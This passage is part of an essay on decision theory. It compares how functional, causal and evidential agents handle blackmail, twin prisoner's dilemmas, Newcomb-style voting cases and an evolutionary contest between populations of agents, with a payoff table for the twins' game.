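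Functional theorists might call the problem unfair because the outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the agent's, but they call Newcomb's problem fair even though its outcome also depends on the predictor's choice. They could more consistently accept the verdict and deny that the agent has lost, as they do for someone who leaves $1,000 beside a full transparent box.

### Changing what the agent wants

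Schwarz agrees that refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin bring real advantages, but he thinks a causal agent with different preferences can have them too. In his version of the twins' game, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the agent cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If the twin stays silent, her own silence makes their total two years instead of ten. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal agent can choose it without any new theory. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in won't pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent who cares about others.

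This is a plausible account of how people came to behave as they do, but the question here is what an agent who wants only money should do. Telling her to want something else does not help her get money. To refuse a mechanical blackmailer's demand for $1,000 when refusing costs $1,000,000, she would have to value her pride at more than $999,000.

Concern for others is also less selective than functional reasoning. With the money payoffs used earlier for the twins, an agent who values both players' winnings equally cooperates even with someone who is certain to defect, because the two players then receive $1,001,000 in total instead of $2,000, though she gets none of it. A functional agent cooperates only if the other player is likely enough to share her reasoning.

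Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think similar problems are common. In one of their examples, ten people each receive $1,000,000 if all of them spend $1,000 to vote, and nothing otherwise. Causal agents who know that the others are causal agents don't vote. Functional agents vote because they expect the others to reason as they do. Evidential agents also vote if doing so makes it more than 0.1 percentage points more likely that all the others vote.

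### Theories competing in a population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper argues that people should adopt whichever theory best maximises utility until a better one is found. The paper reports that FDT performs well on classical games and compares it with its rivals in an evolutionary simulation. Topper's evidential agent gives up smoking even if a shared gene is the only link between smoking and cancer. The tickle defence would give the agent a different strategy, so this way of modelling EDT puts it at a disadvantage from the start.

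To run a contest of this kind, someone must translate each theory into a strategy and decide what the agents know about one another. A simple example shows how much the result depends on these choices. Suppose a fraction x of a population are functional agents and the rest are causal agents, and they meet at random to play the twins' game for money.

| | Average for a functional agent | Average for a causal agent |
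|---|---|---|
| Agents recognise each other's type | $1,000,000 × x + $1,000 × (1 − x) | $1,000 |
| Agents cannot tell types apart | $1,000,000 × x | $1,000,000 × x + $1,000 |

If functional agents can recognise one another, they cooperate among themselves, defect against everyone else and earn more than causal agents whenever their share of the population, x, is above zero. If they can't, they still cooperate as long as x is above 0.001, because that maximises their expected winnings. Causal agents benefit from that cooperation without returning it, so they stay $1,000 ahead. If the type that earns more multiplies faster, functional agents dwindle to about one in a thousand and then start to defect as well. An agent can therefore maximise her expected winnings in every game and still lose ground to her rivals.

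Evidential agents could enter the first contest with the rule "cooperate with your own kind", because each agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. They would then do exactly as well as an equally common group of functional agents. If the programmer instead has them cooperate with everybody, causal agents will exploit them. How EDT ranks against FDT therefore depends on which rule the programmer thinks evidential reasoning supports.
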